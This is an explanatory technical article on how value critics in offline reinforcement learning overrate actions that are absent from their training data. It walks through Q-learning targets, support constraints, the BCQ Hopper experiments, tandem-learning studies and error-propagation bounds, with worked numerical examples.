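# How value critics misjudge actions and outputs unlike their training data

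## Critics, candidates and the limits of their training data

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a value critic is a learned function that estimates how much reward will follow an action. Programs use critics to score several possible actions or outputs, then choose the one with the highest score. But a critic learns from examples, and it returns a number even for an action unlike any of them. That number looks the same as a well-founded estimate. If an error raises the action's score above the others, the program picks that action.

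A candidate is anything that a critic has to score: a robot's next movement, a medical treatment, a language model's whole answer.

### What a critic estimates

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with medical care. The state s describes the patient's condition. A physician or a program takes an action a, such as ordering a test or starting a treatment. The environment responds with a numerical reward r and a next state s′. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

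The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35. Q(s,a) is the expected sum of these discounted rewards when the system takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A critic is a learned approximation to Q, now usually a neural network.

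The data do not contain true values of Q. A typical record holds only s, a, r and s′. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, turns each record into a training target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over all actions a′ possible in s′

Training then moves Q(s,a) toward the target. The reward r in the target is observed, but the other term is the critic's own current estimate of the best return possible from s′. Training a critic on targets that include its own estimates is called bootstrapping.

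The error comes from the maximum. The state s′ is in the data, but the maximum is taken over every action possible there, including actions that nobody took. Suppose that r = 0 and γ = 0.9, and that the data contain one action in s′, which the critic correctly scores at 1. Two other actions never occur in the data, and the critic scores them 0.4 and 3. The target is then 2.7. If neither unseen action is really better than the recorded one, it should have been 0.9. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, illustrate the same problem with one observed action, two unobserved ones and a maximum that falls on an unobserved one. The inflated target is used to update the score of (s,a), a pair that the data do cover, and repeated updates can spread the error further.

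### Training a generator, or ranking what it produces

A generator is the policy or model that produces candidates. Some systems use the critic to train it, and a generator that learns together with a critic is called an actor. This is common where actions are continuous, like the forces at a robot's joints, because a program can't list every action to find the one with the highest score. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes the usual method. The actor outputs an action and the critic scores it. The gradient of the score shows which small change to the action would raise the score, and training adjusts the actor's parameters to move its output that way. The objective is to find the parameters φ that maximise the average of Q(s, π_φ(s)) over the states in the data. This objective doesn't include the recorded actions, so if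 the critic's scores keep rising outside the region the data cover, training moves the actor's output out of that region too.

Other systems leave the generator unchanged and use the critic to rank finished candidates. In best-of-N selection, the system samples N candidates and keeps the one the critic scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a version for continuous control, in which a model that imitates the recorded behaviour proposes several actions, and the algorithm perturbs them slightly and selects the one with the highest Q. A larger N gives the critic more influence. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for training targets built this way, a single sample gives the critic's score for the generator's ordinary behaviour, while a very large N approaches the critic's maximum score over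 everything the generator can produce.

So a score for an unfamiliar action can cause errors at two points, in the training target and in the final choice of action. A method can prevent the first and still face the second. Gulcehre and colleagues deliberately trained the critic using the next action recorded in the data instead of the maximum, and took a maximum only once, at deployment. They note that even this one step requires extrapolation.

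### Support

The behaviour policy is the process that produced the actions in the training data, such as a physician, a human driver, an older program or some mixture. Its support in a given state is the set of actions it takes there with non-negligible probability. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes this as the actions for which π_β(a|s) > ε, where π_β is the behaviour policy and ε is a small threshold. The definition needs a threshold because datasets are finite. An action with a probability of 1 percent has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 visits to the state. A candidate is out-of-distribution if it is outside the support, or so rare in the data that the critic had almost nothing to learn from. This depends on the state, because the same action can be well covered in one state and absent in another.

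A support constraint is a rule that keeps the candidates considered within, or near, the support. In the strict form, given in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), the learned policy must have π(a|s) = 0 wherever π_β(a|s) = 0. This is weaker than requiring the learned policy to resemble the behaviour policy. Levine and colleagues show why the difference matters with the example of a behaviour policy that chooses uniformly at random. Every action is then in the support, so a learner could safely choose the best one every time. A rule that penalises any departure from the recorded probabilities would push the learner to stay random, which is a bad policy.

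When a critic is stored as a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action, training never changes the entries for pairs outside the support of the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset behaves as if an unseen action ended the episode at once and gave a reward equal to the entry's initial value. A neural network shares its parameters across all pairs, so fitting the recorded ones also shifts the scores of the others. Many different functions fit the recorded pairs equally well but disagree elsewhere, and the ordinary training loss has no term that favors the true one. *For SALE* (2023) calls the score of a pair missing from the dataset "effectively a guess".

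A critic guesses the value of some unseen actions better than others. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) separates unseen actions that lie between recorded ones from those that lie beyond them all (formally, outside their convex hull). Only the first kind has data on several sides to constrain the critic's scores.

### Noise, wrong order and extrapolation

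A critic's mistakes have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another. People tend to call them all overestimation, which means a score above the true value.

Even when a treatment has many recorded patients, their average outcome misses the true value by a random amount, because outcomes vary from patient to patient. This error is noise on a well-covered candidate, and more data of the same kind reduces it. If single outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is 0.32 with ten records and 0.03 with a thousand. The remaining noise does some harm, because the highest of several noisy scores comes out too high even when the errors average zero. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove that if m actions share the same true value V, and the errors in their scores sum to zero with a mean square of C, the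 highest score is at least V + √(C/(m−1)). Their remedy, Double Q-learning, selects the action with one set of scores and evaluates it with another. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that the version for deep networks, Double DQN, only partly corrects the overestimation.

A critic can also put covered candidates in the wrong order for reasons that have little to do with noise. The function may be too inflexible to fit them all, or the training loss may give one of them hardly any weight because, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, it weights each pair by how often the pair occurs in the data. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so if 5 is added to every score in a state, the same candidate is chosen. Regret is the true value of the best available candidate minus the true value of the one chosen, and if every score lies within δ of the truth, regret cannot exceed 2δ. For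 covered candidates, records held back from training can help estimate δ.

Fujimoto and colleagues coined the term "extrapolation error" for the gap between a critic's score and the true value that arises because the data do not cover the candidate. No δ can be given for this error. More records from the same behaviour policy do not help if that policy never takes the action. Records held back from training come from the same policy too, so a critic can pass a test on them and still be badly wrong about candidates the data do not cover.

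In one of van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments, these errors arose without noise. Ten actions had identical true values, given by a smooth function of the state, and a polynomial was fitted to each action's exact values at whole-number states, with a different pair of neighbouring states left out for each action. Polynomials of degree six could not match even the points they were fitted to. Polynomials of degree nine matched those points but were less accurate in the gaps left by the missing states, and the maximum over the ten actions overestimated the true value by more.

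Extrapolation error can be positive or negative, and Fujimoto and colleagues describe it as "not necessarily positively biased". Selection makes it harmful because candidates whose scores are too high get picked. A candidate whose score is too low goes unused, which is a loss only if it was really the best. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) makes the corresponding point about bootstrapping, where greedy selection passes on overestimates more readily than underestimates. However, Fakoor and colleagues observe that an inflated score changes no decision if it stays well below the score of a well-established action, or if the policy never proposes the action in question.

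### Ten unseen actions

Suppose a system must choose one of eleven actions in a single state. One action occurs often in the data, and the critic scores it at exactly its true value of 1. The other ten never occur in the data and have a true value of 0. The critic's score for each of these ten has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the score for every action is right on average.

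The highest of the ten scores averages about 1.54. A single unseen action scores below 1 with probability 0.841, so all ten do with probability 0.841^10, or about 0.18. In the other 82 percent of cases, at least one worthless action outscores the good one, and the system takes the worthless action with the highest score. The system's choice has an average true value of 0.18 but an average score of about 1.59. Always taking the known action would have earned 1, so the average regret is 0.82.

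More candidates make this worse:

| Unseen actions | Average of their highest score | Chance that at least one outranks the known action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.99 |

van Hasselt and colleagues simulated errors of this kind and found the same growth. Decision analysts know the effect as the optimizer's curse, and *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* likewise puts the disappointment with thirty options at around twice the standard deviation of the estimates.

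The size of the errors matters even more than the number of candidates. If the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.25, the chance that any of the ten candidates outranks the known action drops from 82 percent to about 3 in 10,000. So ordinary noise on covered candidates is often tolerable, but extrapolation error often isn't. Fakoor and colleagues expect the errors to have far greater variance where data are scarce.

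The example overstates the problem in some ways and understates it in others. A real network's errors on similar actions tend to rise and fall together, so ten candidates may amount to only a few independent draws. But an actor that follows the gradient searches a continuous range of actions, not just ten. The example also treats every unseen action as worthless. In practice, some may be better than anything in the data, and a strict support constraint rules them out along with the bad ones.

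A second critic trained on the same data may well err in the same direction as the first on actions the data doesn't cover. If its errors were independent of the first critic's, its score for the chosen action would average 0, and the inflated score would stand out.

### Trying the action

Now suppose the system can act and learn from the result. It takes the action with the highest score, receives 0, and lowers the score. If another worthless action still scores above 1, it tries that one next. Only about 1.6 of the ten unseen actions score above 1 on average, so if one try reveals an action's value exactly, the system typically tries fewer than two worthless actions before it settles on the good one. Real rewards are noisy, so it will need more tries, but the actions it overrates are the ones it goes on to test. Fujimoto and colleagues allow that the errors may even be useful here, since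 they lead the system to explore.

Interaction does not remove every kind of overestimation. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied DQN, a deep Q-learning program that learned Atari games by playing them, and found that it overestimated the rewards it would receive, in some games by very large amounts. In two of the extreme cases, its scores fell when the overestimation began.

Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, means learning a policy from a fixed dataset, with no new interaction to correct mistakes. There are often good reasons to work this way. Levine and colleagues point out that nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients to learn from the outcomes, whereas hospitals already hold records of past treatments. But in the ten-action example, an offline system that settles on a worthless action cannot discover the mistake, because no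 record contains that action. Further training on the same records provides no evidence against the action's score, and the deployed policy will take the action every time the state comes up.

The system could avoid the problem by imitating the behaviour policy and never consulting a critic. Bista recommends such imitation, known as behaviour cloning, as the first baseline for any offline study, but warns that it cannot easily do better than the behaviour it copies. To do better, the system must sometimes choose differently from the people or programs that produced the data. It then needs an answer to what Levine and colleagues call a counterfactual query, such as what would have happened to a patient under a treatment that the physician did not give.

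## The Hopper experiments that named extrapolation error

An off-policy learning algorithm can, in principle, learn from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning is off-policy, but the deep-network versions in use by 2018 usually trained on data that the learner itself had recently collected. In a paper released that year and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019, Fujimoto and colleagues found that a standard algorithm stopped working when it couldn't collect its own data.

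The main example was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward without falling over. At every time step, the policy sets the forces at the robot's joints. The algorithm was Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which updates the policy, called the actor, by following the gradient of a critic's score.

### Three ways to collect a million steps

In each test, one DDPG agent collected the data. A second DDPG agent, with its own random starting weights, learned from that data. It acted in the simulator only when the researchers measured its performance.

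For the "final buffer" dataset, the researchers trained the first agent for a million time steps, adding heavy Gaussian noise (scale 0.5) to its actions so that the data would cover a wide range of states and actions. They stored everything the agent did, and the second agent then trained on all of it.

In the "concurrent" test, the two agents trained side by side for a million steps. Only the first acted, with milder noise (scale 0.1). Each of its steps went into a shared buffer, and both agents learned from it as it grew.

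For the "imitation" dataset, the researchers trained DDPG from 15 random seeds, kept the five best policies as experts, and had each expert collect a million steps, so the data contain little besides competent hopping.

The researchers tested the second agent every 5,000 steps, averaging its return over ten episodes without noise. To check the critic's scores, they started from 100 recorded pairs of state and action, ran the current policy to the end of the episode, and added up the discounted rewards it received.

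The second agent did much worse than the first in all three tests. With the final buffer, its value estimates were highly unstable and its return suffered, even though the researchers had made the data as varied as they could. With the expert data, it failed to learn. Its actor soon chose actions the expert never took, and its value estimates rose sharply. The million steps of good hopping contained almost no evidence that bad actions are bad, so the data could not correct high estimates for those actions.

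### The same data and a different result

The concurrent test is the most informative because it rules out the obvious alternative explanations. Both agents used the same algorithm and network design and learned from the same buffer. The first agent learned to hop, so the algorithm works and the data contain enough information for it. The second agent still did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable.

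The two agents started with different random weights, and only the first one acted. Suppose the first critic overrates a hard push at the knee. The first actor shifts toward that push, the robot falls over, and the fall goes into the buffer. The next updates lower the push's score. The second critic started from other weights, so it may overrate a hard push at the ankle instead. The second actor shifts toward that push, but nothing steers the first agent toward it, so the buffer never receives the fall that would correct the second critic.

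Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the difference between the two initial policies is enough to produce a large extrapolation error.

### Absent data, model bias and training mismatch

The paper attributes the error to three related causes. The simplest, "absent data," is that the data contain nothing close to the action the policy would take in the next state.

"Model bias" arises when the environment is partly random. The critic should average over all the possible outcomes of an action, but it can average only over those in the data. If a treatment cures half of all patients but the records contain only one patient, who recovered, the cure rate in the data is 100%. Model bias overlaps with ordinary sampling noise. It probably explains little of what happened on Hopper, because the simulated physics are deterministic.

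"Training mismatch" can occur even when the relevant data exist. The new policy may rely on actions that are rare in the data and so contribute little to the training loss. The loss can be reweighted to match the new policy, but according to the paper, this cannot help with state-action pairs that are missing from the data.

### Where the arbitrary number comes from

When the critic is a table, an unseen pair keeps its initial value, so its score is literally arbitrary.

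Take a chain of two steps with discount factor 0.9. In the first state there is one action, which earns nothing and leads to the second state. There the data contain one action, which earns 1 and ends the episode. A second action is possible, but nobody ever took it, and the programmer happened to initialise its entry at 10. Q-learning then settles on these values:

- second state, recorded action: 1
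- second state, unseen action: 10, for ever
- first state: 0 + 0.9 · max(1, 10) = 9

The data support a value of 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 for the first state, but its learned score is 9. Adding a million copies of the same records would not change that score. If the unseen action is really worth 0, the learned policy still picks it and earns 0. The answer would have been right if the programmer had initialised the entry at 0, but only by luck.

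Fujimoto and colleagues define the tabular extrapolation error as the true value of a policy minus the value that the data imply, and show how it builds up. Write p for the true probability of reaching s′ and p_B for its frequency in the data. For a policy that takes action π(s′) in state s′, the error is

error(s,a) = Σ (p − p_B) · [r + γ · Q_B(s′, π(s′))] + γ · Σ p · error(s′, π(s′))

where both sums run over the possible next states s′ and Q_B is the value implied by the data. The first sum is the error made at this step because the data misrepresent what follows the action. The second is the discounted error inherited from later steps. In the chain, if the unseen action is worth 0, its own error is 0 − 10 = −10. The first step is recorded correctly and adds no error of its own, but it inherits 0.9 · (−10) = −9.

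A policy's value is therefore free of extrapolation error for every reward function if and only if the data give the right transition probabilities for every state-action pair the policy visits. In a deterministic environment, a single record of a pair gives its transition exactly, so the evaluation is exact if and only if the policy is "batch-constrained", meaning it never takes an action that the data don't contain for that state. In a stochastic environment, one record isn't enough, and a batch-constrained policy can still have the wrong value.

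This suggests a small change to Q-learning, restricting the maximum to actions recorded in the next state. The paper proves that in a deterministic environment this version finds the best batch-constrained policy, which does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data. The proof assumes the data is "coherent", meaning that every state reached in the data also has a recorded action leading out of it, unless the episode ends there. Whole trajectories satisfy this automatically.

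The guarantee covers only policies that take actions recorded in the data. If the unseen action in the chain really were worth 10, the constrained learner would still take the recorded action and receive 1.

A second small example in the paper uses a critic that generalises across states instead of filling in a table. There are two states and two actions, and only the second action taken in the first state earns a reward, of 1. The data consist of the optimal behaviour, which is to take the second action in the first state and then the first action in the second state to get back. The learner is an older, kernel-based method with no neural network, which estimates the value of an action from records of the same action in similar states. Each action occurs in only one state here, so the method copies its value to the other state. With a discount of 0.9, it scores the second action at about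 5.26 in both states and the first at about 4.74. It therefore learns the wrong policy from optimal data, choosing the second action even in the second state, where that action earns nothing.

### Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning

On a robot with continuous actions, "only actions recorded in this state" is useless as a rule, because the robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice. The paper's algorithm, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), replaces the list of recorded actions with a model that imitates them. To choose an action it does the following:

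1. A generative model takes the state and samples N actions that resemble what the behaviour policy did in similar states. The experiments used N = 10.
2. A second network adjusts each sampled action by a small amount, never more than a fixed limit Φ in any direction. Training pushes these adjustments toward higher scores.
3. The critic scores the N adjusted actions, and BCQ takes the highest.

The generative model is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder network compresses a state and its recorded action into a short random code, and a decoder network reconstructs the action from the state and the code. After training, the decoder alone turns random codes into plausible actions. The researchers clipped these codes to a narrow range to keep the decoder from producing actions unlike those in its training data.

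BCQ trains two critics, and both learn from the same target:

target = r + γ · max over the N actions of [0.75 · (lower score) + 0.25 · (higher score)]

The weighting penalises disagreement between the critics. An action that both critics score at 4 gets a 4, while one with scores of 2 and 8 gets only 0.75 · 2 + 0.25 · 8 = 3.5, although its average is higher. The critics should disagree more where data are scarce, so the penalty also steers the policy away from actions that lead to unfamiliar states. This protection is only partial, because both critics may make the same errors. When BCQ acts, it ranks the candidate actions with just one critic, so it then relies mainly on the candidates being close to the data.

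N and Φ control how much the critic influences the choice of action. With N = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ samples one imitated action and takes it, which is behaviour cloning. As N grows and Φ approaches the full range of possible actions, BCQ approaches choosing the highest-scoring of all actions, which is Q-learning with its extrapolation error. When the researchers raised Φ on the expert data, returns fell and the value estimates became less stable.

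### What BCQ achieved, and where it wobbled

The researchers ran BCQ on Hopper and two other simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with the same hyperparameters throughout. They compared it with DDPG, a version of DQN that split each action dimension into ten bins, and two kinds of behaviour cloning. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task, and its value estimates stayed stable. Plain cloning did best on the expert data, as expected, since every recorded action there was worth copying.

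The most interesting test used imperfect demonstrations. An expert collected 100,000 steps, but it acted at random 30 percent of the time and had noise (scale 0.3) added to the rest of its actions. Cloning did poorly because it copies the random actions along with the good ones. DDPG and DQN also did poorly, but BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy demonstrator. One of the two cloning baselines was BCQ's own generative model without a critic, so comparing it with BCQ shows what the critic and the small adjustments add. The critic's ranking was useful within the data, which contained evidence about which actions were good.

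The researchers also trained a policy solely to choose the actions on which a group of critics agreed most. They tested groups of four and of ten critics, trained on the expert data. The value estimates became stable, but the policy did not stay with the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

DDPG did learn successfully from 5,000 steps of purely random actions on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. These problems were small enough for random actions to cover them. DDPG can therefore learn offline when the data cover the actions that the actor moves toward. BCQ was less stable than its main results suggest. With slightly different hyperparameters, its value estimates on the concurrent HalfCheetah task sometimes became unstable after 750,000 or more updates, though its returns held up. The researchers suspected that the generative model, which is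 meant to keep BCQ's actions close to the data, had begun to produce actions outside the data.

### The tandem experiments

The Hopper experiments did not show how much of the damage came from each of bootstrapping, missing data and the way neural networks generalise. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) used the concurrent test and varied these three factors separately. They called this setup tandem learning, after the bicycle on which two people travel the same route but only the front rider steers.

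Their experiments used pairs of Double DQN programs on Atari games, where the actions are a short list of joystick moves. The active program played and learned, while the passive one started with different weights and trained on exactly the same batches in the same order. Across 57 games the passive program generally failed to learn adequately, so the effect isn't limited to DDPG or to continuous actions.

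The two networks gave similar scores to the actions that the active program usually took, but their scores for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, the networks gave their highest scores to different actions in over 75 percent of states on average. The passive network strongly overestimated values in only about 12 of the 57 games, so a policy can fail without its critic strongly overestimating.

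To test bootstrapping, the researchers computed the passive network's training targets from the active network's scores. Both networks therefore trained on the same targets, which were good enough for the active network to learn to play. The passive network's overestimation disappeared, but its performance barely improved, except in the easiest games. The researchers concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

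A harsher version of the experiment, the "forked" tandem, supports them. One program trains until it plays well, and then the researchers copy it. The original stops learning but keeps playing, and the copy trains on the original's play. Because the copy starts with identical weights, it only has to stay as good as it is. In all but the easiest games, its performance collapsed quickly.

The collapse also happened without Q-learning. The researchers trained the copy to predict the returns that the original had received, with no bootstrapping and no maximum. This is ordinary supervised prediction, and the copy's average error on the recorded actions was small, but its play still collapsed. The returns gave the network little information about actions that the original rarely took, so the scores of those actions drifted while the network was fitting the rest. Some drifted above the score of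 the right action, and the policy chose them because it picks the action with the highest score.

Changes to the data had the effects one would predict if coverage is what matters:

| Change | Effect on the passive program |
|---|---|
| Active program takes more random actions | Substantially better relative to the active one |
| Game itself repeats moves at random | No substantial change |
| Larger store of past data | Somewhat better, but mostly a slower decline |
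| 10–20 percent of data from the passive program's own play | Gap much smaller |
| Half of the data from its own play | Gap gone |

Randomness in the game makes the data noisier but doesn't add new actions, so the second row is a useful control. The last two rows fit the explanation of the concurrent Hopper test, that a learner needs records of its own mistakes.

On small control tasks, the gap also tended to be smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. When the passive program used all the active network's layers except the last and trained only its own last layer, it played about as well as the active program. More training on the same data made the passive program worse, so too little training can't explain the gap.

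Ostrovski and colleagues therefore largely confirm the 2018 diagnosis but correct one part of it. The harm comes from missing and rare data combined with a network that extrapolates freely. But Fujimoto and colleagues had described extrapolation error as entering through the training target, when the target includes the score of an unfamiliar next action. The supervised version of the forked test had no such target and still failed when choosing an action. This supports restricting the candidate actions both in training and when the policy acts, as BCQ does, although the tandem study did not test BCQ.

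In 2020, however, Agarwal and colleagues had reported strong offline results on Atari without a support constraint. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains the difference, since the earlier work used all 200 million steps of a training run, while the tandem programs drew on only the most recent million. Larger datasets helped only modestly in their own experiments, so the explanation is plausible, but they did not establish it.

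### BCQ among later methods

BCQ is now mainly a historical reference point. An early successor was BEAR (2019), whose inventors thought BCQ stayed too close to the behaviour policy. Later methods also proposed actions and ranked them, but used more expressive generators. Researchers still run BCQ as a baseline. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) compares against it on D4RL, the usual collection of offline test datasets, and *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reruns the original code. But *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves BCQ out of its comparison of thirteen methods on D4RL. The best of the thirteen averages 92.8 on the simulated-robot tasks, against 53.8 for behaviour cloning.

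A newer method isn't necessarily better suited to a given problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) compares BCQ with two later methods on controlling the flow of packages. Conservative Q-learning, which trains the critic to score unseen actions low, raised estimated value by 23 percent, against 10.5 percent for BCQ. But that estimate comes from another learned critic, and conservative Q-learning had a far worse average immediate reward than the existing controller, while BCQ roughly matched the controller. BCQ also varied least between random seeds and cut the time spent throttling the flow by 7.7 percent, against 3.2 percent.

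The broadest comparison is by Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They tuned up to ten methods on each of 114 datasets. A score of 0 means the performance of a random policy and 1 means the average return in the dataset. The table gives the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarter of datasets:

| Group of tasks | Datasets | BCQ | Behaviour cloning |
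|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| PointMaze (moving point in a maze) | 8 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 12 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| MuJoCo (Hopper and similar robots) | 28 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Kitchen (robot arm, human demonstrations) | 3 | 0.16 | 1.74 |
| Atari | 52 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The margins of error are wide for the small groups. BCQ had the highest PointMaze score of all ten methods and also led on datasets produced by scripted controllers. But the choice of datasets can raise its rank. Omi and colleagues found a subset of 12 on which BCQ comes first overall. With published settings, BCQ ranked ahead of implicit Q-learning, a later method that never evaluates the critic on unseen actions, but it ranked behind after tuning.

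On Kitchen and Atari, BCQ fell far short of the behaviour it learned from, although by the tabular theorem a batch-constrained learner should at least match it. The theorem assumes a table and a constraint that holds exactly, and deep BCQ has neither. The Atari variant allows an action only if its estimated probability is high enough relative to that of the most likely action. Omi and colleagues tried only low thresholds, from 0.01 to 0.1, so fairly rare actions could remain eligible, and each game's dataset had only 100,000 steps. That may account for part of the failure. Even on Hopper with expert data, BCQ scored 0.64, compared with 0.82 for cloning on a filtered version of the same data.

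## How one wrong estimate spreads: the HalfCheetah and gridworld experiments

BCQ keeps its candidates close to the recorded actions. If they can stray too far, inflated scores get into the training targets, but if they must stay too close, the learner can only imitate. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) worked out how an error spreads between states and what the learner loses when its actions are restricted.

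The opening test trained Soft Actor-Critic, a standard actor-critic method, on fixed datasets of different sizes. The datasets held expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward. The returns were negative, which is worse than standing still, yet the critic's value estimates were so high that even their logarithms were large positive numbers.

The gap between estimates and returns remained as the dataset grew, because the expert still hardly ever took the actions that the critic overrated. The problem resembles overfitting, in which a network fits the noise in a small sample, but more data from the same source should reduce overfitting.

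### The error recursion

Let Q_k be the critic after k rounds of training and Q* the true value of acting optimally. Two errors matter for each state and action:

- the total error ζ_k(s,a), which is the distance between Q_k(s,a) and Q*(s,a)
- the new error δ_k(s,a), which is the distance between Q_k(s,a) and the target that round k was supposed to fit

The total error is at most the new error plus the distance from the target to Q*. The target and Q* contain the same reward, which cancels. What remains is γ times the difference between two maxima over next actions, one using the old critic's scores and one using the true values. Two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference for any single action, so

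ζ_k(s,a) ≤ δ_k(s,a) + γ · E[max over a′ of ζ_{k−1}(s′,a′)]

where E averages over the possible next states. The maximum falls on the next action with the largest error. That is probably an action missing from the data, because training never directly reduces the error there.

Suppose the new error is 1 everywhere in every round, the discount is 0.99 and the critic starts exactly right. The bound on the total error is 1 after one round, 1.99 after two, 9.6 after ten and 63 after a hundred, and it approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. This is the worst case, since real errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

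A ceiling of 100 is too low to explain the enormous HalfCheetah estimates. It applies when the new error stays at 1, but Fakoor and colleagues describe a cycle that makes the error grow. An inflated target raises the score of a recorded action. Because the network generalises from that action, the scores of unseen actions rise too, which inflates the next target further.

A small overestimate can be enough to cause this. If every step earns a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.99, the true value is 100. Suppose the network always scores some unseen next action 0.5 percent above the recorded one, and the target uses that score. The learned value then settles at 198. With an excess of 1 percent, it settles at 10,000, and above about 1.01 percent, it grows without limit.

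The tandem experiments later showed that a policy can also fail without bootstrapping. This is compatible with the recursion because the new error δ comes from missing data and generalisation, and the discounted term then passes it on.

### What a restriction gains and costs

Kumar and colleagues then considered updates that take the maximum only over a permitted set of policies, written Π. Their bound on the average loss in value, compared with optimal behaviour, is

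loss ≤ γ/(1−γ)² · C(Π) · D + α(Π)/(1−γ)

D measures the critic's new error. It is the largest average error that any permitted policy would encounter at each recorded state, averaged over the states in the data. Permitting an action missing from the data can make D large.

C(Π) is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the recorded states. For each k, let c(k) be a factor such that, k steps from the start, no sequence of permitted policies reaches any state more than c(k) times as often as it occurs in the data. C(Π) is a weighted average of these factors, with weights (1−γ)²·k·γ^(k−1) that sum to 1. If permitted policies can reach some states up to three times as often as they occur in the data, at every k, then C(Π) is 3. If they can reach a state that the data never contain, C(Π) is infinite and the bound is useless. The smallest possible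 value is 1, which the researchers illustrate with a set containing only the policy that produced the data.

α(Π) is the suboptimality constant, the price of the restriction. It assumes a critic that already knows the true values and asks how much one update loses because the maximum runs over fewer policies. Suppose the best action in the next state is worth 10, the best permitted one is worth 8, and the discount is 0.9. The update then loses 0.9 · 2 = 1.8. If that is the largest loss anywhere, α(Π) is 1.8, and repeating it at every step could cost up to 18.

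Enlarging Π lowers α(Π) but raises C(Π), and usually D as well. The bound is much too loose to predict an actual return. At a discount of 0.99 the multiplier on critic error is 9,900, so an error of just 0.01 permits a loss of 99 even when C(Π) is 1. (The proof in the paper's appendix also has an extra factor of 2 there, which the stated theorem omits.)

For a support constraint, the threshold ε controls the trade-off. Π contains every policy that avoids actions the behaviour policy takes with probability below ε. Raising ε rules out more rare actions, which lowers C(Π) and raises α(Π). The paper proves that C(Π) is finite as long as the data cover every state that the permitted policies can reach, but it may still be large. With a discount of 0.9, an ε of 0.1 and a rarest reachable state that makes up 1 percent of the data, the proof guarantees only that C(Π) is at most 811 times its value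 for the behaviour policy.

### The gridworld

The researchers illustrated the trade-off on a small grid, where they could compute the true values and map the errors. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach the bottom-left. The behaviour policy heads for the bottom-right corner instead, with occasional random moves. They compared three kinds of update:

- **Unconstrained.** The maximum runs over every move. Large errors at moves that the data barely cover spread into the states that the data cover well.
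- **Support-constrained.** The maximum runs only over moves that the behaviour policy makes often enough. The errors stay mostly in the poorly covered region, and the restriction costs little.
- **Behaviour-only.** The update evaluates the behaviour policy and takes no maximum. Less error spreads, but the values describe a policy that walks to the wrong corner.

The results are shaded maps of one grid, so they illustrate the theory but don't measure how often it holds. The support constraint also depends here on the behaviour policy's random moves. If that policy had never deviated from its route, the moves toward the goal would have been outside the support, and the constraint would have ruled them out.

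### Matching the probabilities or only the support

A distribution constraint, unlike a support constraint, requires the learned policy to give actions roughly the same probabilities as the behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues objected to this requirement and argued that BCQ in effect imposes it. Levine and colleagues later illustrated the same objection with a uniformly random behaviour policy.

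Suppose a behaviour policy picks each of ten actions 10 percent of the time, and one action is worth 1 while the others are worth 0. A support constraint with a threshold of 5 percent permits all ten, so the learner can take the good action every time and earn 1. A constraint can instead limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With a limit of 0.1, the learner can take the good action only about 26 percent of the time, and with a limit of 0.5, about half the time. The limit must be at least 2.3 for the learner to take it every time.

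But a limit of 2.3 is dangerous on other data. If the behaviour policy takes some action once in a thousand visits, the same limit lets the learner take it about 43 percent of the time, although the critic has almost no data on which to base its score. No single limit suits both cases, but a 5 percent support threshold handles both correctly.

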